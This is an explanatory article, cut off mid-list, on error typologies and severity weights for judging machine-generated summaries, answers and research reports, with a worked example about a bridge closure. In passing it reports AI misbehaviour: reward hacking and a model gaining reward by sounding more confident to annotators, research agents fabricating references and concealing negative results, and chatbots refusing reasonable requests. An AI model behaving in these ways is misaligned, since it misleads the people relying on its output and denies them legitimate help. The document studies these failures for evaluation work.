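# Error categories and severity weights for judging long generated texts

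## What an error annotation records and what it is for

An error annotation records the location, type and severity of one mistake in a text. To judge a text, evaluators annotate every mistake they find and compute a score from the annotations. Translation companies developed the method in the 1990s for manuals and software. Researchers later applied it to machine translation, then to machine-written summaries and longer chatbot answers, which can contain a dangerous error even when almost every sentence is correct.

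The usual alternative to listing errors is one overall judgment, either a mark on a scale or a choice of the better of two texts. Translation specialists call this holistic evaluation, and the listing of errors analytic evaluation. *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM)* (Lommel, Uszkoreit and Burchardt, 2014), which set out the best-known framework for listing errors, explains that analytic evaluation takes far more labour than holistic evaluation but, unlike it, identifies specific errors that someone can fix.

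Listing a text's errors and giving it an overall score may be more similar than they look. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, argue that anyone who scores or ranks translations has already noticed errors and weighed them, without writing them down. On that view, an error list makes this step explicit, and one list can yield many scores, since a publisher of legal notices and a publisher of travel guides can weight the same errors differently. But the argument leaves out merits such as a well-chosen example, which a grader may reward but an error list doesn't record.

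In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) estimated how much weight people implicitly give to different types of error when they rate a text overall. One group of crowdworkers rated 900 texts, most of them by language models, from 1 to 5, and a different group answered ten yes-or-no questions about errors in the same texts. In a regression of the ratings on these error labels, a refusal to answer the request lowered the rating most, while factual errors and misstatements of what the request had said lowered it much less. A developer who saw only the ratings would hardly notice if a model started getting facts wrong.

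### The parts of a record

The span is the stretch of text that the annotator highlights, which may be one digit or a whole paragraph. The category comes from an error typology, which defines the categories annotators may use and gives rules for choosing between them. The severity level is a grade such as minor, major or critical. In the instructions that Freitag and colleagues wrote for their annotators, a major error may confuse or mislead readers, while a minor error is one that readers would notice but that wouldn't cause them to lose any meaning. Errors in the same category can differ in severity. For example, a missing comma is normally minor, but not when it changes what the sentence means.

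*MQM Terminology*, a working glossary hosted by the web standards body W3C, describes an error list roughly as one entry per error, with its location, type, exact words, severity level and root cause. The root cause is useful to a translation company that wants to retrain someone. An annotator can seldom know the root cause of a language model's error, so annotations of model output rely on the other fields.

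To get from the list to a number, evaluators give each severity level a severity weight, the penalty points that one error of that level costs. They may also give each category a category weight, a multiplier that makes all its errors count for more or less. The penalty total is then

P = s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + … + sₙcₙ

where sᵢ is the severity weight of error i and cᵢ its category weight. MQM comes with default weights and with formulas that relate the total to the length of the text, and its users often change both.

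An error of commission is a mistake in something the text says, and it has a span that annotators can highlight. Omissions have no span in the text because the information that should be there is missing. Freitag and colleagues had annotators mark the missing words in the source instead. This works for translation because nearly everything in the source should appear in the translated text.

### From translation scorecards to chatbot answers

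Clients usually cannot read the translations they buy. For a long time they relied on bilingual reviewers, who disagreed, often over matters of taste. Lommel and colleagues (2014) give the example of a translation from English into Korean, whose grammar marks several levels of politeness. If the client has not specified a level, one reviewer might judge the translation very good and another might judge it inadequate.

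From the late 1990s, companies turned to scorecards, which were spreadsheets or simple forms where the reviewer assigned each error a category and a severity and got a percentage score. Two scorecards became widely used. The LISA QA Model, from the Localization Industry Standards Association, had twenty-five error types and covered software and its documentation. SAE J2450, which SAE International released in 2001, had seven and covered only automotive service manuals. Because both graded severity, misspelling "receive" as "recieve" lowered the score less than omitting "not" from a critical instruction. A client could write a minimum score, such as 99%, into the contract.

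Companies then used both scorecards on texts the scorecards weren't designed for, and altered them to fit. A translation that scored 99% on one company's version might score 93% on another's, so the scores couldn't be compared. The association closed in 2011 with a revision of its model still in draft.

MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics) grew out of that unfinished revision, in a project funded by the European Union. *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (Lommel, Burchardt and Uszkoreit, 2013) presented an early version, but the 2014 paper is the one usually cited. The designers offered a catalogue of error types instead of another scorecard. By October 2014 it held 114 types arranged in a tree, with broad types such as accuracy at the top and mistranslation or omission beneath them. Evaluators were to pick the few that a job needed, based on the purpose of the text. A missing sentence is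 an error in a full translation, but subtitles have to drop part of the speech to stay readable. Lommel and colleagues therefore wanted reviewers to ignore omissions in subtitles unless they seriously hinder understanding.

Summaries pose a similar difficulty to subtitles, because they leave out most of their source on purpose. *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2020) applies MQM to news summaries with a scheme of eight error types called PolyTope, and counts an omission only when a key point is missing. Someone therefore has to decide what the key points are before anyone can mark an omission.

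The error categories for answers to open questions differ even more from those for translation. Hosking and colleagues drew up ten error types to fit many tasks, and tried them on news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Several would be familiar to a translation reviewer, but not refusing a reasonable request, for example, or acting like a person by offering to make a phone call. Their annotators marked only whether each error type occurred anywhere in the response, so the annotations don't include spans or severity levels. In dialogue, a reply can also contradict earlier turns or fail to take them into account.

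The method has meanwhile remained in regular use in translation. According to *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024), the annual machine translation conference WMT has used MQM for its official human evaluation since 2021. On its W3C page, the *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Community Group*, which develops the framework, lists updating it for generative AI among its purposes.

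### Diagnosis, comparison and training

Diagnosis is the oldest use of error annotation and the easiest to defend. Huang and colleagues applied their eight error types to ten summarizers on a sample of 150 news articles. Two of the summarizers differed only in coverage, a component that tracks which parts of the source the model has already used so that it does not repeat itself. With coverage, duplications fell from 68 to 11, while additions, meaning unnecessary material from the source, rose from 117 to 143. The overall score went up, so an engineer would need the separate counts to find the increase in additions and act on it.

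Error lists are also used to compare systems, and they can produce a different ranking from other methods. A summarizer called Bottom-Up ranked fifth of the ten on ROUGE, an automatic score that counts the words a summary shares with one written by a person. It ranked ninth on the error score, with 287 omissions and 68 misrepresentations of its source. Freitag and colleagues had professional translators re-annotate entries to the 2020 WMT translation competition. One English-to-German entry was a human translation that linguists had deliberately paraphrased. WMT's own raters had ranked it last of ten, but it ranked third on the error lists, behind two other human translations.

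The raters' expertise seems to explain most of that reversal. Freitag and colleagues also asked professional translators for a plain score from 0 to 6 with no error marking, and those scores ranked the systems much as the error lists did, with the paraphrase again in third place. They maintain that error lists separate close rivals better, and point to two Chinese-to-English systems that scored 3.95 and 3.99 on the professionals' scale but 5.48 and 5.19 in MQM penalties. However, the two scales have different lengths. As a share of the distance between the best and worst machine systems, the gap is about 29% on the professionals' scale and 35% in MQM penalties, so the error lists separated these two systems only slightly better.

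The two methods agreed far less on single segments, which are roughly a sentence each. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orderings match exactly, was about 0.5. The study used the MQM result as the reference, so it cannot show which method worked better on single segments. That question matters a lot for the third use, training a model, because each training score applies to a single text.

Training of this kind usually begins with a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns one number meant to predict how people would judge the response. Developers commonly show people two responses to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and adjust the reward model until preferred responses tend to get the higher number. In the standard version, the probability that people prefer response a to response b is σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the number the reward model returns and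 σ is the logistic function, which maps any difference to a value between 0 and 1. Training raises the probability of the choices people made. The reward model can then score new responses without further human judgments.

The policy is the language model that developers want to improve. In each round of training, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. An optimisation algorithm then changes the policy's parameters to make responses with high scores for their prompt more probable and those with low scores less probable. Developers generally add a penalty for drifting far from the original model, because the reward model's scores are least trustworthy on text unlike its training data. After many rounds, the policy writes responses that the reward model scores highly, but these may not be what people wanted. Researchers call it reward hacking when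 a policy's measured reward rises while what the reward was meant to measure stays the same or gets worse.

A preference records which response won, while an error list also records what was wrong and where. The negative of the list's penalty total can serve as a reward. Both kinds of human judgment have been used to train models. Huang and colleagues cite Stiennon and others (2020), whose summarizers improved markedly when trained on human evaluations instead of reference summaries. Freitag and colleagues mention that Rei and others (2020) tuned COMET, an automatic translation metric, on MQM labels.

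Error marks introduce their own biases into training. Hosking and colleagues prompted models to write either cautiously or assertively, then compared a sample of crowdworkers' error marks with marks they had made themselves. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive texts. If a model is rewarded when such annotators mark fewer errors, it could increase its reward by sounding more confident.

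### One report, two summaries

Suppose that a council publishes a report on the closure of a bridge, and that two systems summarise it for residents who need to know how to get about. Evaluators first agree on eight key points:

1. The bridge closes to all traffic on 3 March.
2. An inspection found cracks in two steel girders, which is the reason for the closure.
3. The repair will take fourteen weeks.
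4. Cars and lorries must use the ring road.
5. Ambulances will follow a separate diversion that adds nine minutes to the trip to hospital.
6. Pedestrians and cyclists can cross by a temporary footbridge.
7. The work will cost £2.4 million.
8. Residents can put questions to engineers at a meeting on 18 February.

Summary A has 200 words, and an annotator records the following:

| No. | Where | What is wrong | Category | Severity level |
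|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | "will close on 13 March", first sentence | The date is 3 March | Wrong fact | Major |
| A2 | "from 13 March", last sentence | The same wrong date | Wrong fact | Major |
| A3 | The second sentence about the footbridge | It repeats the sentence before it | Repetition | Minor |
| A4 | "in respect of the matter of lorries" | Clumsy but clear | Awkward phrase | Minor |
| A5 | No span; key point 5 | The ambulance diversion is missing | Omission | Major |

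Summary B has 100 words:

| No. | Where | What is wrong | Category | Severity level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | "the undertaking of the repairing" | Clumsy but clear | Awkward phrase | Minor |
| B2 | No span; key point 5 | The ambulance diversion is missing | Omission | Major |
| B3 | No span; key point 2 | The reason for the closure is missing | Omission | Minor |

The severity levels depend on what residents would do with the summary. Anyone who trusts the date in A will think the bridge is open for ten days when it is closed. A family deciding whether to wait for an ambulance needs to know about the nine minutes. Leaving out the cracked girders is a minor error here because they don't affect anyone's route, though a councillor reading for the budget might well grade it higher. Lines A1 and A2 record the same error in two places, and the table does not specify whether A should be penalized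 once or twice.

Both summaries are short for this kind of measurement. In the 2024 paper, Lommel and colleagues say that an error-based score means little for a sample of under about 250 words, unless the sample is the entire text. Each summary is an entire text, so the scores don't depend on which passage the evaluators picked. A second annotator could still grade B3 as major, or find nothing clumsy in A4.

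## Choosing the error categories

The tables for Summaries A and B use four categories: wrong fact, repetition, awkward phrase and omission. A narrower list could change the winner, even without weights. If annotators look only for wrong facts, they find two in A and none in B, so B wins. If they look only for omitted key points, they find one in A and two in B, so A wins. Choosing categories means deciding what matters in a text, and researchers have decided differently for summaries, open-ended text, long answers, dialogue and research reports.

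### News and book summaries

Several later studies reuse the seven types of factual error from *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021). The types come from linguistics. Frame semantics divides a statement into a predicate (the event or relation), its main participants, and circumstances such as time and place, while discourse theory describes how statements connect. An error can occur in any of these parts or connections, and two more types cover statements that annotators cannot check against the source. The invented examples below apply the seven types to the bridge report.

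| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | The event or relation doesn't match the source | "The council has rejected the repair." |
| Entity | A main participant, or an attribute of one, is wrong | "Cyclists must use the ring road." |
| Circumstance | The time, place or manner is wrong | "The bridge will close on 13 March." |
| Coreference | A pronoun or other reference points to the wrong thing, or to nothing | "Cars must use the ring road. They can cross by the footbridge." |
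| Discourse link | The order or causal link between statements is wrong | "The bridge closed, and an inspection then found cracks." |
| Out of article | The source doesn't contain the information | "The bridge carries 12,000 vehicles a day." |
| Grammatical | The grammar is so bad that the sentence has no clear meaning | "The bridge repairing fourteen closes." |

The wrong date in Summary A is a circumstance error. The clumsy phrases in both summaries pass, because minor faults of grammar don't count.

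Three crowdworkers judged each of 4,942 sentences from 2,250 summaries of articles in two news collections. In CNN/DM, 43% of the summaries had at least one factual error, most often a wrong entity or a bad reference. In XSum, where each summary is a single sentence that rewords the article more freely, 92% did, and information from outside the article was one of the two most common errors. These rates are for summarizers from 2020 and earlier. The newest of them, such as BART, made fewer errors within statements, so errors in the links between statements made up a larger share of their errors. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) tested three automatic metrics on the same summaries and found that they generally did worst on discourse errors.

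A book summary can be accurate in every sentence and still be impossible to follow. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) built *SNaC* for this problem. They started from the linguist Tanya Reinhart's three conditions for coherence (connectedness, consistency and relevance) and fitted their error types to the mistakes that models made. Four types concern coherence: a new character without an introduction, a reference to an event or object the reader has never heard of, an abrupt change of scene, and an inconsistency. Unexplained characters were so frequent that they got their own type, unlike unexplained places. Three more types concern language: repetition, ungrammatical text and unclear pronouns.

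Goyal and colleagues studied coherence errors in summaries of books and films written by GPT-3 and smaller language models. Three experts annotated ten summaries, and eleven crowdworkers annotated 150 more, with three people on each. They marked about 9,600 spans, and Goyal and colleagues put the coherence errors at about 30 per summary. Agreement varied so much between error types that a single figure for the whole typology would hide the differences. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the crowdworkers reached 0.69 for unexplained characters but only 0.10 for missing references, since people differ in how much background they need.

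In *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), four proofreaders read GPT-4's summaries of 100 newly published books without any preset error categories. They highlighted whatever confused them and wrote a question about it. The researchers then sorted the 1,193 annotations into eight types: entity omission, event omission, causal omission (missing reasons), discontinuity, salience (details that do nothing for the plot), language, inconsistency and duplication. They had chosen not to use SNaC's list because it fitted older models. The two lists still overlapped a good deal, but causal omission and salience were new. Language errors had become rare, at fewer than one per 100 sentences.

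The three "omission" types in this scheme do have spans, because the summary mentions a person or event without explaining it. Other proofreaders checked the marked spans and agreed that 79.7% were confusing, but this check did not measure how many confusing passages were left unmarked.

Under these eight types, A and B would tie with one error each. A's second sentence about the footbridge is a duplication, and B's missing reason for the closure is a causal omission. Annotators would miss the wrong date, because Chang and colleagues didn't show them the source and A gives the same wrong date both times. They would also miss the ambulance diversion, since neither summary mentions it.

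### Open-ended text, long answers and dialogue

A model that continues a story or answers a question usually has no source text for annotators to compare its output with. Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, gave language models a one-sentence news prompt and had crowdworkers mark problems in the paragraph that followed. Their framework, Scarecrow, has ten types in three groups:

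- Language errors: bad grammar or usage, departing from the prompt, redundancy, self-contradiction and incoherence.
- Factual errors: bad arithmetic, wrong encyclopedic facts and violations of common sense.
- Reader issues: technical jargon, and claims that a reader would have to look up, which the researchers call "Needs Google".

They drafted the error types from linguistic analysis and from errors they had seen, then revised them in pilot rounds where 30 crowdworkers made 750 annotations. They wanted a list that lay readers could learn in an hour or two. In the main study, about ten people annotated each of 1,300 paragraphs, producing 41,000 spans. GPT-3 made fewer factual and common-sense errors than the smaller GPT-2 models, but its grammar and arithmetic were no better than the best smaller model's. The plateau in grammar seems not to have lasted, since the proofreaders found few language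 errors in GPT-4's book summaries two years later.

Human-written articles received the most "Needs Google" and jargon marks, so Dou and colleagues removed reader issues before comparing total error rates. If they had kept these issues in, human journalists would have lost points for reporting things that readers didn't already know.

Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) drew on earlier studies of what makes long answers good to choose five categories for judging them: misconceptions in the question, factuality, relevance, completeness and references (which include examples and analogies as well as links). Three specialists in each of seven fields compared GPT-4's answers with the most upvoted Reddit answers to 698 questions, and marked 1,800 spans. Both kinds of answer did well on factuality and relevance and badly on completeness and references. GPT-4 invented web links, while the people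 on Reddit strayed off topic.

The same specialists found false assumptions in about 40% of the questions on technology and economics. Sachdeva and colleagues record these as errors in the question and leave them out of the answer's score. This is fair to an answer that corrects the assumption, but an answer that accepts it makes a separate error, and annotators need to know which other category covers that error.

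For dialogue, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, collected candidate labels from earlier chatbot research and revised them in pilots until they had sixteen. Ten describe faults. A response may be uninterpretable, antisocial, unempathetic, redundant or irrelevant, or it may ignore what the user just said. It may also contradict common sense, known facts, the chatbot's earlier words or the user's. The other six labels describe welcome or neutral behaviour, such as asking a follow-up question or changing the subject. Annotators answered yes or no to each label for every chatbot turn in 400 conversations of about 30 turns each. The four chatbots, all from 2021 or earlier, were almost never antisocial, but they contradicted common sense in about 15–20% of their responses and ignored the user in about 10%.

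Pugachev, Fenogenova and colleagues (2025) dropped spans and counts altogether. For *REPA* they took 1,003 requests in Russian, showed annotators two responses to each, and asked which was better on ten error types:

- whether the response follows the request
- factuality
- repetition
- switching into another language
- relevance
- harmfulness
- fluency
- self-contradiction
- breaking off mid-sentence
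- refusing a reasonable request

Annotators could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad. They didn't have to decide whether A's wrong date was one error or two, because A would lose on factuality either way. But the design didn't record how much better one response was than the other.

The best of the six models in REPA changed with the error type. By Elo rating, a Llama 2 model came first on factuality and on the overall choice, and a Mistral model came first on fluency and self-contradiction. However, three rating systems ranked the same model first on only two of the ten types, so a single first place is weak evidence that a model is best. Relevance is also easy to confuse with repetition, because annotators judged it by asking which response had "less redundant information". Summary A would lose on both because of its repeated sentence.

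### Research reports, symptoms and causes

Deep research agents search the web in many steps and write up what they find. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) presents a typology of errors in these agents' reports. The team had five language models from different developers examine agents' work and propose names for the errors. It merged similar proposals into 51 concepts, then reduced these to 14 categories over three rounds in which human experts annotated samples and talked through their disagreements.

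The 14 categories fall under reasoning (28% of the failures), retrieval (33%) and generation (39%). The largest category, at 19%, is "strategic content fabrication", meaning professional-looking methods, terms or references that have no basis. Insufficient searching follows at 16%, and misunderstanding the request accounts for 11%. These agents' failures are much harder to spot by reading than those of GPT-3 in 2021, which was marked down for bad grammar and self-contradiction.

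The list combines symptoms, which annotators can find in the report, with causes, which they have to infer from how the agent worked. For example, an invented reference is a symptom, and insufficient searching may be its cause. If an annotator marks both, the penalty total may count one failure twice. The OPPO team found that the two tend to occur together and interprets this as poor retrieval leading to fabrication, but an obscure topic could cause both. The word "strategic" also implies an intention that annotators cannot observe.

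Later typologies record how or where a failure appears separately from its cause. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) labels each failure with the stage where it becomes visible, from ideation to review, and its root cause. Failures that look different can therefore share a cause, and failures at the same stage can have different causes. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) has separate fields for the type of fault, its symptom and its root cause, and looks for recurring combinations. Developers rated its categories as relevant to their debugging, but the paper notes that this doesn't establish that the list is complete.

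Symptoms are a better basis than causes for scoring a text. If a summary gives the wrong date for a bridge closure, the harm to a resident who arrives to find the bridge closed is the same whether the summarizer misread a table or made the date up. Engineers need to know the cause, and they may be able to find it in an agent's log of its searches and calculations.

An error type can be defined by its symptom even when its name suggests a cause. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which sorts the failures of research agents by stage, has a type called "laziness" but defines it as running an experiment on very few samples. Two annotators can agree on whether that happened without having to judge the agent's character.

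### True to the source or true of the world

In FRANK, "factual" means faithful to the source article. Pagnoni and colleagues give the example of an article reporting that clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have begun. A summary stating that China has begun trials contains an error even if the statement is true, because the article doesn't mention China. This definition suits summaries, which are meant to report the content of a source. It also makes annotation feasible, since annotators can check every claim against one document.

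An answer to an open question has no source document to check it against, so Sachdeva and colleagues define factuality as accuracy "as per verifiable facts". One specialist, for example, marked the claim that uranium is a fairly rare element as false and cited the World Nuclear Association. Scarecrow's category of encyclopedic errors is narrower. It covers only claims that the annotator already knows to be wrong, so the label depends on who is reading. Goyal and colleagues cite a a study in which only 12% of the words that at least one of ten annotators marked as an encyclopedic error were also marked by a second.

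The definition of an error can change which summary has fewer errors. Suppose "3 March" is a misprint in the council's report and the bridge really closes on 13 March. If we judge the summaries against the report, A still has five errors and B has three. If we judge them against the world, A's two date errors disappear and B, which copied the report's date correctly, gains at least one, so A has three errors and B has at least four. The system behind A was right by accident, so it would be odd to praise it, but residents would be better off with its summary.

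Evaluators can use separate fields to record whether the source supports a claim and whether the claim is true. Reports by research agents probably need both, since an agent can accurately quote a mistaken web page, or make a true claim but cite a page that doesn't support it. Checking truth takes much longer than checking support, so it may be worth doing only for claims that someone would act on.

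### How many categories

Annotators tend to agree more on whether a sentence contains an error than on the type of error. In FRANK, their agreement on whether a sentence was factual was 0.58, measured by Fleiss' kappa, which like alpha corrects for chance. For sentences that all three annotators had called unfactual, agreement on the error type was 0.39. A short list of categories leaves fewer boundaries between types to disagree about and provides more examples of each type to analyse.

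Pagnoni and colleagues argue that a longer list of error types helps even when judges only have to decide whether a text is factual. They say that breaking "factual" into defined types made the judgment more objective. The majority verdict of their crowdworkers agreed with an expert's at 0.86, compared with 0.65 for three crowdworkers in an earlier study. But they also trained their workers, required more than 85% on a qualifying test and kept testing them as they worked. Any of these measures could account for the improvement.

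Rare error types are commonly merged as a compromise. *FRSUM* (2022) puts FRANK's coreference, discourse-link and grammatical errors into a single "other" type on the grounds that they seldom appear in generated summaries. But their frequency depends on the summaries. Coreference errors were among the two most frequent types in the CNN/DM part of FRANK, and errors between statements were the hardest for automatic metrics to detect. A developer using the merged list wouldn't notice if one of the merged types became more common.

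Finch and colleagues have done the most careful pruning so far, testing their sixteen labels in four ways. They measured whether two annotators agreed on a label, whether it predicted how people rated the conversation, whether it distinguished between chatbots, and whether it added information beyond the other labels. Some labels did well on one test and poorly on another. Contradicting common sense was one of the best predictors of a poor rating, but it separated only two of the six pairs of chatbots at the 5% significance level. Contradicting known facts separated all six pairs, but knowledge-related labels predicted ratings poorly.

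Pruning by the second test alone would therefore remove the factual labels, and the typology would under-report factual errors, as Hosking and colleagues found that overall ratings do. The third test has a similar weakness. The antisocial label did not separate any pair of the four chatbots at the 5% level because they almost never gave offence, but an evaluator would still want to know if another chatbot did.

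*MISMATCH* (Murugesan, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2023) instead proposes a single list of thirteen error types intended for seven tasks, from translation to image captions. Each type is a difference between the generated text and a reference text, such as a changed number, a negation or missing information. These differences are regular enough for a program to generate, and the researchers trained a model on about 160,000 artificial examples. The model identified the correct type in 98% of the artificial examples it hadn't seen. Even after further training on human ratings, its predictions for news summaries correlated only weakly with those ratings, with a Kendall's tau of 0.30.

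The scheme also depends on having a reference text. An open question can have many good answers that share little with one another, so if one served as the reference, most of the content in the others would count as extra and most of its own as missing. Error lists made for one task also don't transfer easily to another. Goyal and colleagues found that stories by GPT-3 mostly repeated themselves and had almost none of the unexplained characters and sudden scene changes that are common in book summaries.

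### Overlaps, leftovers and ties

When two categories fit the same words, annotators can pick one or record both. FRANK allows several error types per sentence. In Scarecrow each span has exactly one type, but spans may overlap, so an annotator can mark the same words again under another type. In the chatbot study every label was a separate yes-or-no question, and annotators worked on one to four labels at a time. Recording every category that applies takes longer. The final set of chatbot labels took a median of 15.2 minutes per conversation, compared with 2.8 minutes for rating the whole conversation on eight scales.

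Labels can overlap without being redundant. A chatbot that responds to a question about someone's holiday by talking about tax fits both "ignores the user" and "irrelevant", but Finch and colleagues found that each of these labels added information about quality that the other labels lacked.

Exclusive categories make totals simpler, but they also make the counts depend on one another. Dou and colleagues observe that GPT-2 Small's text was so often incoherent that it left little room for self-contradiction, and that larger models at first scored worse on self-contradiction because their text was coherent enough to contain it. SNaC had no rule making categories exclusive, but its crowdworkers still tended to skip a missing reference when the same passage was ungrammatical. A new model with better grammar can therefore get a higher count of coherence errors than an older one even if its text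 is just as coherent.

A typology also needs a category for problems that fit no other, or annotators will force them into the nearest one. FRANK's "others" category held only about 1% of the errors, which its designers regard as evidence that the seven types are complete. Scarecrow's "incoherent" category is also a catch-all, covering text that is confusing but has none of the other language errors. Goyal and colleagues kept their three language types partly to give crowdworkers a place for faults unrelated to coherence. If the leftover category grows, the typology probably needs a new type, and a short note with each entry will help define it.

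When an error fits two categories equally well, the judge needs a written rule for choosing between them. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), in which a language model sorts the failures of AI agents, puts a failure under missing expertise if the answer to "Would a domain expert have avoided this mistake?" is yes. This rule is easy to apply but too broad, because an expert would also have avoided many arithmetic slips, which are meant to go under implementation bugs.

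*AgentRx* (2026) has the judging model answer a few yes-or-no questions about each category before it chooses one. For example, before blaming an agent for departing from its plan, the judge must confirm that the agent was pursuing the right goal and had the information it needed. Questions like these show where two judges disagree, but they can't fix a category that is too broad. The same checklist's "invention of new information" category also covers leaving out relevant information, so fabrication and omission would get the same label.

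For the bridge summaries, evaluators could tell annotators to go through these questions in order and stop at the first yes:

1. Does the report contradict it? Mark a wrong fact.
2. Is it absent from the report? Mark it unsupported.
3. Would a resident draw a conclusion from it that the report contradicts? Mark it misleading.
4. Is it no use to someone who needs to get about? Mark it irrelevant.
5. Has the summary already said it? Mark a repetition.
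6. Is it clear but clumsy? Mark an awkward phrase.
7. Is something else wrong? Mark it "other" and write a note.

Annotators would check separately for missing key points. The marks on A and B do not change, but the order matters for harder sentences.

### Three hard cases

"Ambulances will have their own diversion" is true, but a reader may well conclude that ambulances will arrive as quickly as before, when the report says that the trip to hospital will take nine minutes longer. None of FRANK's seven types applies, because every part of the sentence matches the source. Under the categories for long answers, it would be a failure of completeness. Calling it an omission is also reasonable, since adding the nine minutes would fix it, but that label treats the sentence the same as a summary that never mentions ambulances, which wouldn't give readers false reassurance.

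Annotators may use a "misleading" category for any sentence they would have written differently, so they should have to write down the false conclusion a reader would draw and point to the passage in the report that contradicts it. Even then, agreement will probably be low, because each annotator imagines a different reader. The category is still hard to do without for research agents. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* identifies overclaiming while concealing negative results as a failure pattern, and an agent can do that without writing a false sentence.

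The council's report neither supports nor contradicts the claim "The bridge carries 12,000 vehicles a day". The claim's label depends almost entirely on the scheme. *Benchmarking Llama2, Mistral, Gemma and GPT* (2024), for example, reuses FRANK's annotations and renames the out-of-article type "irrelevant".

| Scheme | Label for the traffic figure |
|---|---|
| Pagnoni and colleagues | Out-of-article error, even if true |
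| *Benchmarking Llama2, Mistral, Gemma and GPT* | Irrelevant |
| Murugesan and colleagues | Out of reference |
| Sachdeva and colleagues | Factuality error, but only if the facts show it to be wrong |
| Dou and colleagues | "Needs Google", a reader issue and not an error |

"Irrelevant" is the least helpful of these, because a traffic figure could be highly relevant to someone planning a journey. The list of questions above separates "unsupported" from "wrong fact" because evaluators can add the two counts together if they later decide that both errors deserve the same weight, but they couldn't split a merged count without annotating everything again.

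Suppose the report mentions in passing that the bridge opened in 1931, and a summary gives the year as 1913. Under the order above, this counts as a wrong fact, although it could reasonably be labeled irrelevant, because no resident needs the year and deleting the sentence would fix both problems. If annotators labeled such errors only as irrelevant, a system that invents trivial details would appear to make no factual errors, and the same habit could produce a wrong closing date next time. Annotators can add "irrelevant" as a second label so that the editor knows to cut the sentence instead of correcting the year. But if the second label also carries penalty points, one wrong year will be penalized as two mistakes.

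## Deciding what counts as one error

Annotators can agree on everything that is wrong with a sentence and still count different numbers of errors, because the count depends on where one error ends and the next begins. *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (Thomson and Reiter, 2020) describes this problem in computer-written reports of basketball games. Three crowdworkers who followed the sport marked every inaccuracy in 21 reports of about 289 words each, and the researchers merged the marks into a list of 418 errors. When both numbers in a result such as "30-20" were wrong, some annotators marked one error and others marked two. The researchers followed their guidelines and recorded two.

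Thomson and Reiter estimate that sports reports must average fewer than one error each to be publishable, and preferably about 0.1. A limit like this only works with fixed counting rules, since a publisher could otherwise meet it by counting several errors as one.

### From free spans to whole texts

Suppose a third system summarises the council's report in one sentence: "The bridge will close on 13 March for a ten-week repair, which will cost £4.2 million." The date, the duration and the cost are all wrong. How many errors the sentence contains depends on the unit of counting.

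| Unit | What it merges | What it splits | Errors in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free span | Whatever the annotator highlights together | Wrong words that the annotator highlights separately | 3, if annotators highlight narrowly |
| Sub-sentence | All errors within one clause | Errors on either side of a comma | 2 |
| Sentence | All errors in the sentence | A mistake that runs over two sentences | 1 |
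| Atomic claim | Different faults in one piece of information | Details that share a sentence | 3, out of 5 claims |
| Whole text | All errors of the same category | Errors of different categories | 1, and still 1 if other sentences have wrong facts too |

When annotators choose how much text to highlight, one who highlights an entire sentence records one error where a more careful colleague records three. Guidelines therefore usually ask for narrow spans. Freitag and colleagues told their translators to record two errors if a sentence contained two mistranslated words. Dou and colleagues asked for the smallest span that contains the problem, because researchers can later widen a narrow span to the whole sentence but can't recover the details from a wide one.

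Evaluators can also count the words inside the spans instead of the spans themselves. Dou and colleagues mostly did this, and it affected their results on repetition. GPT-3 repeated itself in about as many places as the smaller models, but its repetitions were longer, so it looked worse by words than by spans. Freitag and colleagues ignored length, reasoning that it adds little once the category and severity are known. Counting words would work badly for Summary A. Its wrong date is one or two words long and its repeated sentence perhaps a dozen, so the repetition would count for more than the wrong date, which sends people to a closed bridge.

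A program can easily find sub-sentences by splitting the text at commas and other punctuation, but the error count then depends on the punctuation. A comma after "13 March" would turn the two errors in the example into three without changing any facts. Fine-Grained RLHF, a method for training language models on error marks, uses sub-sentences for some error types and sentences or whole texts for others.

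Judging each sentence as a whole is quicker, but it is too coarse for factual errors, because a sentence with one wrong detail out of four gets the same mark as a sentence that is wrong throughout. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that ChatGPT's biographies averaged 4.4 pieces of information per sentence, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Evaluators could add a "partly supported" label, but Min and colleagues warn that its definition may be subjective and lead to low agreement.

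Some errors span more than one sentence. In the basketball reports, a sentence about one team might be followed by "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points". Thomas did score 15 points, but for the other team. Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, describe a competition between methods for finding such mistakes. The best automatic system checked each sentence separately and found none of these context errors.

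When the whole text is the unit, annotators only decide whether an error type occurs anywhere in it, as Hosking and colleagues' annotators did. This is faster and avoids arguments about error boundaries, but a summary with one wrong fact gets the same label as a summary with ten. The label is nearly useless for long texts, because almost all of them have at least one error.

### Splitting a text into atomic claims

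Min and colleagues define an atomic fact as a short sentence conveying one piece of information. Their human evaluation of biographies had four steps:

1. They asked a model to write a biography of each of 183 people who had a Wikipedia page.
2. InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, split each biography into atomic facts, and annotators corrected the list.
3. Other annotators labelled each fact as supported by Wikipedia, not supported or irrelevant.
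4. The researchers divided the number of supported facts by the number of all facts in the biography, and averaged the result over the biographies that the model had agreed to write.

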